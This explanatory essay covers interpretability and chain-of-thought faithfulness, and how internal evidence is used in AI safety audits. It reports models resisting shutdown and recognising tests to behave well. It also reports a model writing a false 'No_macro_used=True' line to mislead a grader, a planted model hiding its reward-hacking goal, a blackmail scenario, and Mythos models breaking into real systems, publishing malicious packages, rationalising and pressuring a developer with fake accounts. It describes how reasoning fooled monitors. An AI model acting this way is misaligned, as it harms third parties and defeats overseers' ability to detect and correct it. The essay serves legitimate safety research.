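Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements in the maths problems led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic led to one 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B but weaker for a small model trained on R1's reasoning, which was generally less likely to follow errors.

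The Brown experiments suggest another way to read the low figure for school maths. A model that can solve a problem easily is good at detecting a wrong number, and may stop using the text only when it detects one. The high figures are also ambiguous. Among the MMLU subjects, errors had the most effect in "global facts", at 53.7%. Those questions mostly test recall, so the model probably didn't need to write out steps to answer them. More likely, it lacked reliable knowledge of the facts and followed a confident false statement. A problem can be difficult because it takes many steps or because the model lacks the knowledge, and only the first kind of difficulty is a reason to work through the problem in writing.

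A model can rely on the written reasoning without following its argument. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models a finished chain of thought and asked only for the answer. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9% without the chain and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, and shuffling all its words still left it at 69.6%. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference. Once the steps are written, models seem to use them more as a collection of useful facts than as an argument. The order may still matter while a model is writing the steps, because it can't add 12 and 10 before it has worked out the 12.

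How difficult a question is depends partly on the size of the model. Using a probe on the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer early in the full R1's chain of thought. In the smallest version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the text. Written reasoning may therefore help a small model reach its answer even on questions where a large model mostly doesn't need it.

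A model's written reasoning seems to match its computation best on problems that take more steps than the model can manage in one pass, when it can do each step. The closest example is R1's work on the graduate-level science questions. On easier problems, the model often has the answer before it writes the reasoning. On harder problems, the text and computation can still differ, because a model that can't do a step may make one up. In the three calculations Anthropic gave Haiku, the hardest step was finding the cosine of 23423, and that was the one Haiku made up.

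## Judging whether the findings make the reasoning understandable

The attribution graph for Haiku's made-up cosine explains one number in one answer. People who rely on a model usually want to know how it reasons in general, and researchers disagree about whether findings like this will ever explain that. Some have changed their minds in recent years, in both directions.

### Reasons for optimism

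In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also described problems caused by not understanding models. The law requires an explanation for some decisions. Models predict DNA and protein sequences well, but the patterns they find often give biologists no insight. And it is hard to judge whether an AI system is sentient without knowing what happens inside it.

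One reason to think researchers can understand a model's reasoning is that they can run precisely controlled experiments on it. Nanda, who is less optimistic than Amodei, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that neuroscientists can't rerun a brain in exactly the same conditions with one neuron changed, whereas interpretability researchers do the equivalent all the time. But such experiments don't guarantee understanding, since Jonas and Kording could experiment freely on their simulated processor and their methods still pointed to "Donkey Kong transistors".

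The case therefore also depends on what researchers find, and they keep finding parts that make sense. Cammarata estimates that most neurons have one main job, and he reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He says his retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. This might be so if training favours compact procedures, because some of them may be compact enough to explain. For example, a network that memorised every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need to store 10,000 answers, but a table for adding the last digits needs only 100 entries.

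Reading the attribution graphs for a 1,000-token chain of thought would take one person about a year. A thousand AI agents could in principle do it in two hours, and Cammarata hopes to see experiments run "at agentic scale". But agents can also produce wrong explanations a thousand times faster. Claude Opus 4.7 did little better than guessing when it had to use example texts to tell similar-looking features apart. Automation will therefore help only if there is an easy way to find the mistakes.

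### Reasons for doubt

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field had failed because of "a flawed foundational assumption". A system as complex as a large network may have no true description short enough for a person to understand. At two bytes per weight, the largest Gemma 3 takes up 54 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 50,000 long novels. If much of that consists of facts and rules of thumb that don't follow from one another, any readable summary must leave most of it out.

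This is a good argument about the model as a whole, but a weaker one about a single answer. Nobody can summarise an encyclopaedia in a page, but it's easy to explain how to look something up and which entry supplied a fact. Similarly, "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" is a short explanation of one of Haiku's answers, even if Haiku's weights have no short description. The explanation is incomplete, because Haiku also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

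Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a position between the two. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as having some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

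*The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that studying an advanced AI system's internals in fine detail wouldn't reveal what it will do, because its interaction with its environment is plausibly computationally irreducible. This means that there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run the process. That may limit long-range forecasts, but someone explaining an answer the model has already given doesn't need a quicker way to learn the outcome.

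Nanda himself no longer sees a path to understanding models deeply and reliably, and he doesn't expect interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive. One reason, Wiblin suggested in the interview, is that even if researchers understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

A short calculation shows how much depends on where the gaps are. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a deceptive plan, and uses a method that would detect such a plan with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

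$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%. But understanding 90% of a model's activity doesn't make $d$ equal to 90%, because deception might involve the activity that the methods handle worst. If the method would catch only 20% of such plans, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 10% to 8.2%. An investigator can estimate $d$ by planting plans in test models, but can't be sure that a plan that arose on its own would be as easy to find.

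### Mechanism or the right level of description

An engineer can predict the pressure in a tyre from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Perhaps models are similar, and it would be more useful to describe their beliefs and goals than their neurons. Even *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* accepts that coarse descriptions could make reliable predictions about unfamiliar situations, though only within a limited scope.

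One of DeepMind's investigations supports this. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Researchers read its chain of thought and suspected the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they had explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations.

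A coarse description, such as "the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", can also fail. Nanda gives this example in the Wiblin interview, citing a well-known paper in which David Bau's research group edited a model to place the tower in Rome. The description seemed natural because the edited model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But later work found that a prompt such as "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?" could also produce the answer "Rome".

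Nanda explains this by comparing the model's factual memory to a database. The edit added a record for Rome so strong that it drowned out other facts, but it left the record for Paris in place. Someone could have expected the mistake about Obama from knowing this, but not from knowing only that the model "believed" the tower was in Rome. Nanda thinks methods for making models "forget" dangerous knowledge often have the same flaw. They suppress the knowledge without removing it, and anyone with full control of the model can undo that fairly easily.

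Understanding a model doesn't always require knowing the mechanism, but we can't know in advance whether a higher-level description will hold. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour also has limits, since the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told that shutdown took priority.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic explanation should show how a trained system works as a whole. They criticise explainable AI's divide-and-conquer strategy for failing to do this. They want researchers to use methods from the life sciences to work out how the parts are organised to perform the system's functions. By that standard, labelling every neuron would be only a start, just as a list of cell types doesn't explain digestion.

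Even the units of such an explanation are uncertain. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by asking how training selects among circuits and concluded that the harder problem is defining a circuit. The main source of confusion was deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, which the author had first treated as a detail to settle later. Experiments that find several valid circuits for the same behaviour also suggest that circuits are hard to define.

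### When a cause is also a reason

Interventions identify what caused a model's answer, but people who ask how a model reasoned usually want its reasons. A reason has to support the answer, as the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru supports "sol". In Turpin's tests, models chose an option because it was in the same position as all the correct answers in the prompt's examples, which is no reason to think the option is correct.

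A cause can have the right content and still not work as a reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be free of the weight. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish would have been a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he never acted on it. Similarly, a researcher could find "spider" in a model's activations and show that it affects the answer, even though the concept disturbs the computation without serving as a premise.

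The swap experiments help rule this out. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6, and after they replaced France with China, it gave the right answers for China to four different questions. A disturbance alone would be unlikely to produce the right answer every time. The answers fit the meaning of the new concept, which is good evidence that the model was using the concept as a reason. There is no such evidence for number words, because swapping them at normal strength never worked.

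The same approach can show when a model's stated reason isn't its actual reason. Haiku wrote as if it had found a cosine of 0.8 and then used it to get 4, but in the attribution graph, the user's 4 was one of the causes of the 0.8.

Whether a cause looks like a reason can depend on the level of description. A model that adds with a clock-like code, in which angles stand for digits, might reach an angle of 180°. No one would give that angle as a reason for answering 95. But it stands for a last digit of 5, and adding angles works because it mirrors adding numbers. Once a researcher translates the angle into the digit, the cause can be recognised as a step in a calculation.

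### Asking the same of people

Doctors, judges and loan officers explain their decisions without anyone inspecting their brains. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that calls for transparent algorithms often hold machines to a higher standard than people. They thought the kind of reasons people give one another should generally be enough for machines too. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* makes a similar complaint in its title.

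People don't reliably report the causes of their own choices. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Turpin and colleagues found much the same in language models.

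But people have other reasons to trust one another. They share a kind of brain and much of their experience, so a patient can guess fairly well how a doctor will act in an unusual situation. Models can solve graduate-level problems and then fail in ways nobody expected. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect every loan applicant at once, whereas a bad loan officer affects one branch. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms.

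People don't always accept human explanations at face value either. To detect discrimination in hiring, researchers send employers matching applications under different names and compare the responses. This is in effect a hint test on people, needed because an employer's stated reasons may not be the real ones. So although the comparison with people is a good argument against demanding an account of every neuron, it doesn't justify accepting a model's explanation untested, especially when a model is so much easier to test than an employer.

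### A standard based on prediction

A working standard for understanding, which doesn't require agreement about levels or reasons, is that someone who has the explanation should predict the model's behaviour in new cases better than someone who doesn't. The explanation utility measure from the survey by Barez and colleagues does this by counting correct predictions. A stricter version asks for probabilities and gives each person a Brier score:

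$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{value of the explanation} = B_{\text{without}} - B_{\text{with}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the person gives to some behaviour in case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose someone with an explanation answers 90% every time, and the behaviour occurs in 8 cases out of 10. Their score is 0.17, so the explanation improved it by 0.08 compared with always answering 50%. If they had answered 80% every time, they would have scored 0.16. The measure therefore penalises explanations that make people overconfident, which matters because Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

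For example, the standard could separate two explanations of how Haiku adds. If Haiku carries the one, as it says it does, we would expect it to miss a carry occasionally and give an answer that is ten too low, but only on sums that need carrying. Given the separate paths for size and last digit, we would expect errors in both directions, even without a carry. On 31 + 24, a size estimate of 61 would be closer to 65 than to 55, the correct answer. Anyone could check these predictions by collecting Haiku's mistakes.

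The comparison is fair only if both people see the same examples of the model's past behaviour, because those examples can be informative by themselves. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding* proposes a benchmark that tests how well any method predicts a model's behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings. In a pilot on a small Gemma model, a probe on the residual stream scored 0.501 on unfamiliar kinds of data, while predictions from features of the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104.

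The proposal describes 0.501 as chance, but chance is 0.25 under the formula above. Either the pilot's scoring adds up the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, or the probe was confident and often wrong. In both cases the probe was useless on the new data. One probe on one small model is weak evidence about other methods, but the result shows why an explanation based on internals should have to outperform a simple behavioural one.

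Some experiments test whether researchers can find the explanation. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. DeepMind's team considers this a good but imperfect test of understanding. The researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could also have found the goal through a clever search of the text.

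People mean more by understanding than the ability to predict. A copy of the model would predict its outputs perfectly but explain nothing, so the standard concerns what a person can do with an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more, defining mechanistic interpretability as producing falsifiable explanations that describe real causes inside the model. An explanation could pass the prediction test without describing those causes, so the test is a minimum requirement.

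### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It said it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. When the goal is understanding, the task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do.

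One reason for the change was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. For the first six months, it mainly tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. The team says it learned little from this about whether autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. It learned much more once it compared them with simple probes on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

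Another reason was that a very simple method had worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a direction from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the direction came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

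The result supports using simple tools more than it supports the claim that researchers had understood the model. The team notes that such a direction could contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour that the subtraction seemed to uncover. The team doesn't think that happened here.

Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answers "Maybe?" It accepts that it has given up on complete reverse engineering but doesn't think AI safety requires that. Nanda has said his outlook moved from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. A commenter who years earlier had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

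### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

The reasons he gives have more to do with changes in the models than with disappointing methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these incidents often means finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team has invested a lot in that work.

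Anthropic's team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction instead of only through the smallest components. Lindsey's group also used objective tasks differently from DeepMind's, at least in 2025. It explored a question freely until it had an idea of what was going on, then used a task to check the result. DeepMind's team praises the group's record but doubts that most researchers could work this way without getting lost.

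### The case for continuing with full reverse engineering

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simple baselines on a metric, only the work that beats them survives, whether or not it produced any understanding. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The objection is fair for a metric like detection accuracy, but it is weaker when the task is to predict the effect of an intervention, which is hard to do consistently without understanding something about the model.

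Other critics think important discoveries rarely come from planning for useful results. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it. Both claims are hard to test, and the team finds it hard to say how many people are really attempting full reverse engineering.

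A more specific worry is that a proxy task can only measure a problem that someone has already thought of. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might reveal the safety problems of future models. Even for a known problem, a proxy task may be a poor measure. DeepMind's team acknowledges that a lie detector could pass its benchmark by spotting phrases like "I should lie now" and then miss real deception.

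Cammarata's work challenges the evidence behind the change of course. If networks are understandable as they are, sparse autoencoders gave poor results because they are a bad tool, not because of a limit on what people can understand. DeepMind's team made its decision ten months before his essay appeared. But Anthropic announced its new priorities after both the essay and its own researchers' encouraging results on neurons had appeared, so better units of analysis evidently didn't persuade the company to return to its old plan.

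DeepMind's team says it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse engineering if it verifiably worked. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 would be a good network to test this on. If he mostly understands that network, he should be able to predict its mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of images better than someone who has seen only its outputs.

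## Using internal evidence in safety decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before researchers agree on how well anyone understands it. They may also have to find out why a model did something harmful. Evidence from a model's internals has helped with both, but how far developers can rely on it depends on what other evidence supports it.

### Explaining odd behaviour before a release

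Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations during a conversation that ended in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian.

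The model doesn't seem to have guessed that the user was Russian from the word "vodka" in the prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team then looked at five conversations that had each switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

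This made the team suspect the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, the model would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The team later found training examples like this. This is the audit's best-supported finding, because the faulty examples are in the training data whether or not the description is true. Retraining the model without them would be the surest way to test whether they caused the switching.

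In another case, the internal evidence made the model's behaviour look less sinister. The auditors gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output but that it should report results accurately, so it might have been deceiving the user on purpose.

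The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the team concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch rather than planned to hide it. An attribution graph also suggested that Opus had worked out the answer early. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's 492. The graph doesn't rule out deception, and the user got a misleading report either way. But a developer would fix excessive trust in a stored answer differently from a plan to deceive.

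The NLA's descriptions were more worrying for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had not written anything about this motive. The script shows that the line is false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

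### Recognising a test without saying so

A good result on a safety test means less if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and its written reasoning may not mention this recognition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-lens during alignment tests, and that deleting these concepts could cause harmful behaviour. This fits the earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often after researchers weakened its awareness of being tested.

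Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure suspicion that Opus 4.6 doesn't write down. In one of their tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the example they give, Opus didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

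The team took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses. A second model checked them for signs that Opus recognised it was being tested, and a single sign was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the second model agreed with them 97% of the time.

There is no record of what Opus really took the situation to be, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of real coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and in 7 of those 10 sets the written reasoning never mentioned a test. Adding a direction for being tested raised the rate on all six sets the team tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 sets to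 look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something like suspicion of a test, but they don't show how common that suspicion is. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but the suspicion was also missing from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote it. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing tests. If one test has a much higher rate than another, a developer should put less weight on good behaviour in it and try a more realistic version.

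### Finding a planted goal

To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, the team used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These included biases toward chocolate in recipes and against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

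An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model, using different tools in different runs. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the reason behind them. The J-lens has had some success with models like this one. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

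NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They added nothing for agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

This NLA began as a copy of the trained model, so some of its mentions of reward models may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. That hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the model's goal, but it weakens the claim that the model was using the study while it wrote a recipe.

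The choice of layer also affected the results. Text from an NLA trained on a layer near the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while text from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the layers mentioned only particular biases. Auditors who had trained only the later-layer NLAs could have concluded that the habits had no common cause.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

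Suppose a detector catches 80% of the transcripts in which a model conceals rule-breaking. Suppose it also wrongly flags 4% of innocent transcripts, about the rate at which the NLA measure flagged real coding work. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is a real case, 100,000 transcripts divide up as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent transcripts | 3,996 | 95,904 | 99,900 |
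| Total | 4,076 | 95,924 | 100,000 |

With $p$ for the base rate, $d$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance that a transcript is a real case is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{80}{4{,}076} \approx 2\%$$

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{20}{95{,}924} \approx 0.02\%$$

A flag raises the chance that a case is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50, so about 98% of flags are still false alarms. If there is no flag, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,800.

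Investigators can follow up a flag by running other methods on the same transcript. If a second method with the same error rates also flags it, the chance of a real case rises to 29%, and if a third does too, it rises to 89%. These figures hold only if the methods make unrelated mistakes. Two NLAs trained on the same summaries, for example, might share a bias and make the same mistakes.

A negative result gives investigators nothing to follow up, so they have to rely on a hit rate that may be lower for natural cases than for planted ones. Checking more of each transcript would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. If errors at each token were independent, a method that falsely flags 4% of innocent transcripts when checking 50 tokens would flag 56% when checking 1,000.

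One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, while no number of clean transcripts can show that it never does. If auditors check $n$ transcripts, rule out every false alarm and find no real case, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

For 3,000 transcripts and a hit rate of 80%, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 800 conversations. A model that handles a million conversations a day could still misbehave in 1,250 of them. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones the auditors sampled. Training a model against an internal monitor may make these figures useless, because the model can learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

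### Investigating real break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

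Mythos kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the reason for the attack. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The best evidence against the original explanation came from behavioural experiments. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of actions. Anthropic also reran the point where Mythos was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. Mythos wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise about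 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Telling Mythos bluntly that the host was real did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

Anthropic then looked for doubts that Mythos hadn't written down. One tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. This is weak evidence, because even if every one of those sentences concealed a doubt, an elevated word at one position would multiply the odds of a doubt by only 1.4, raising a 50% chance to 59%.

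The NLA results are harder to interpret. Of 234 actions in which Mythos explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions suggesting that it was real. Anthropic gives no matched control for this figure, so we don't know how often such descriptions would appear in a genuine simulation. Some may also have only described what was on the screen. For example, one correctly described a real Stripe payment page as having loaded.

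Anthropic also questioned the models about the incidents and applied NLAs to their answers. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was rationalising. But a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" could just summarise the answer, since Mythos was arguing that its environment was simulated.

The comparison was somewhat better for an unreleased research model involved in another incident. In 225 answers, the model said it wouldn't attack a real target, but in 210 of them it carried on with its task anyway. Ten of those 210 showed the same signs of rationalising, while Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model stopped. But if it stopped in only the remaining 15 answers, they would show no signs about half the time even if the underlying rate were the same 10 in 210.

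Anthropic considers the internal evidence on Mythos inconclusive by itself. It places more trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. The internal evidence agrees with the behavioural experiments, but the conclusion that Mythos's reasoning was biased would be almost as strong without it.

The incident also shows why investigators want evidence that doesn't depend on the written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos's actions, because references to a simulation in the reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

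Anthropic's original search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others in which the model also had internet access, including one with a fourth break-in. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. The scan did find all four known incidents again, which is modest evidence that it could recognise such cases.

In a separate test by UK AISI, Mythos used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos the most aggressive model tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

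Anthropic's own simulations can't settle this. Mythos took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of one scenario, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were less likely to write that the scenario was simulated, but they may still have represented it internally as simulated. Measuring these unwritten representations in the old and new models would be a good use of internal evidence.

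### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

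In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

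Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own on the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during publication.

METR's main reason for agreeing depended little on internal evidence. Evaluators can test what a model is able to do without examining its activations, although a model that deliberately underperformed would mislead them. Internal evidence matters more for the claim that no severe misalignment has gone unnoticed, which is where METR found Anthropic's case weakest. That claim rests on a negative result, so supporting it requires knowing how often the methods used detect misalignment when it is present. Internal evidence will also matter more as models improve, because developers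 will no longer be able to rely on limited capabilities to keep the risk low.

### Wording the conclusion

Anthropic's first account of the break-ins wrongly treated "Claude wrote that this was a simulation" as "Claude believed it". A careful report would state what the investigators measured before what they infer, and would avoid "knew" and "believed" unless several kinds of evidence agree. "We found no evidence of deception" means very little unless the report states where the investigators looked and how often their method finds known cases of deception.

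| Evidence | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| One reading from one tool | "A description of this activation mentioned a test. We have not confirmed that the model represented one." |
| Slightly more readings than in a matched control | "Signs of doubt were more common than in the control (11.6% against 8.2%). This weakly suggests that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state." |
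| A measure that passes several checks | "The model probably represented being tested in some transcripts where it did not say so. We use the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often this happens." |
| An intervention that changes behaviour | "Weakening this representation made the model misbehave more often in these tests. It probably affected the model's behaviour there, though the intervention may have had other effects." |
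| Confirmation from outside the model | "The internal evidence pointed to faulty training examples, and we found them. They are the likely cause." |
| Nothing found | "We checked 3,000 coding transcripts and found no cases. Our method catches 80% of planted cases and may catch fewer natural ones. We did not check other kinds of work." |
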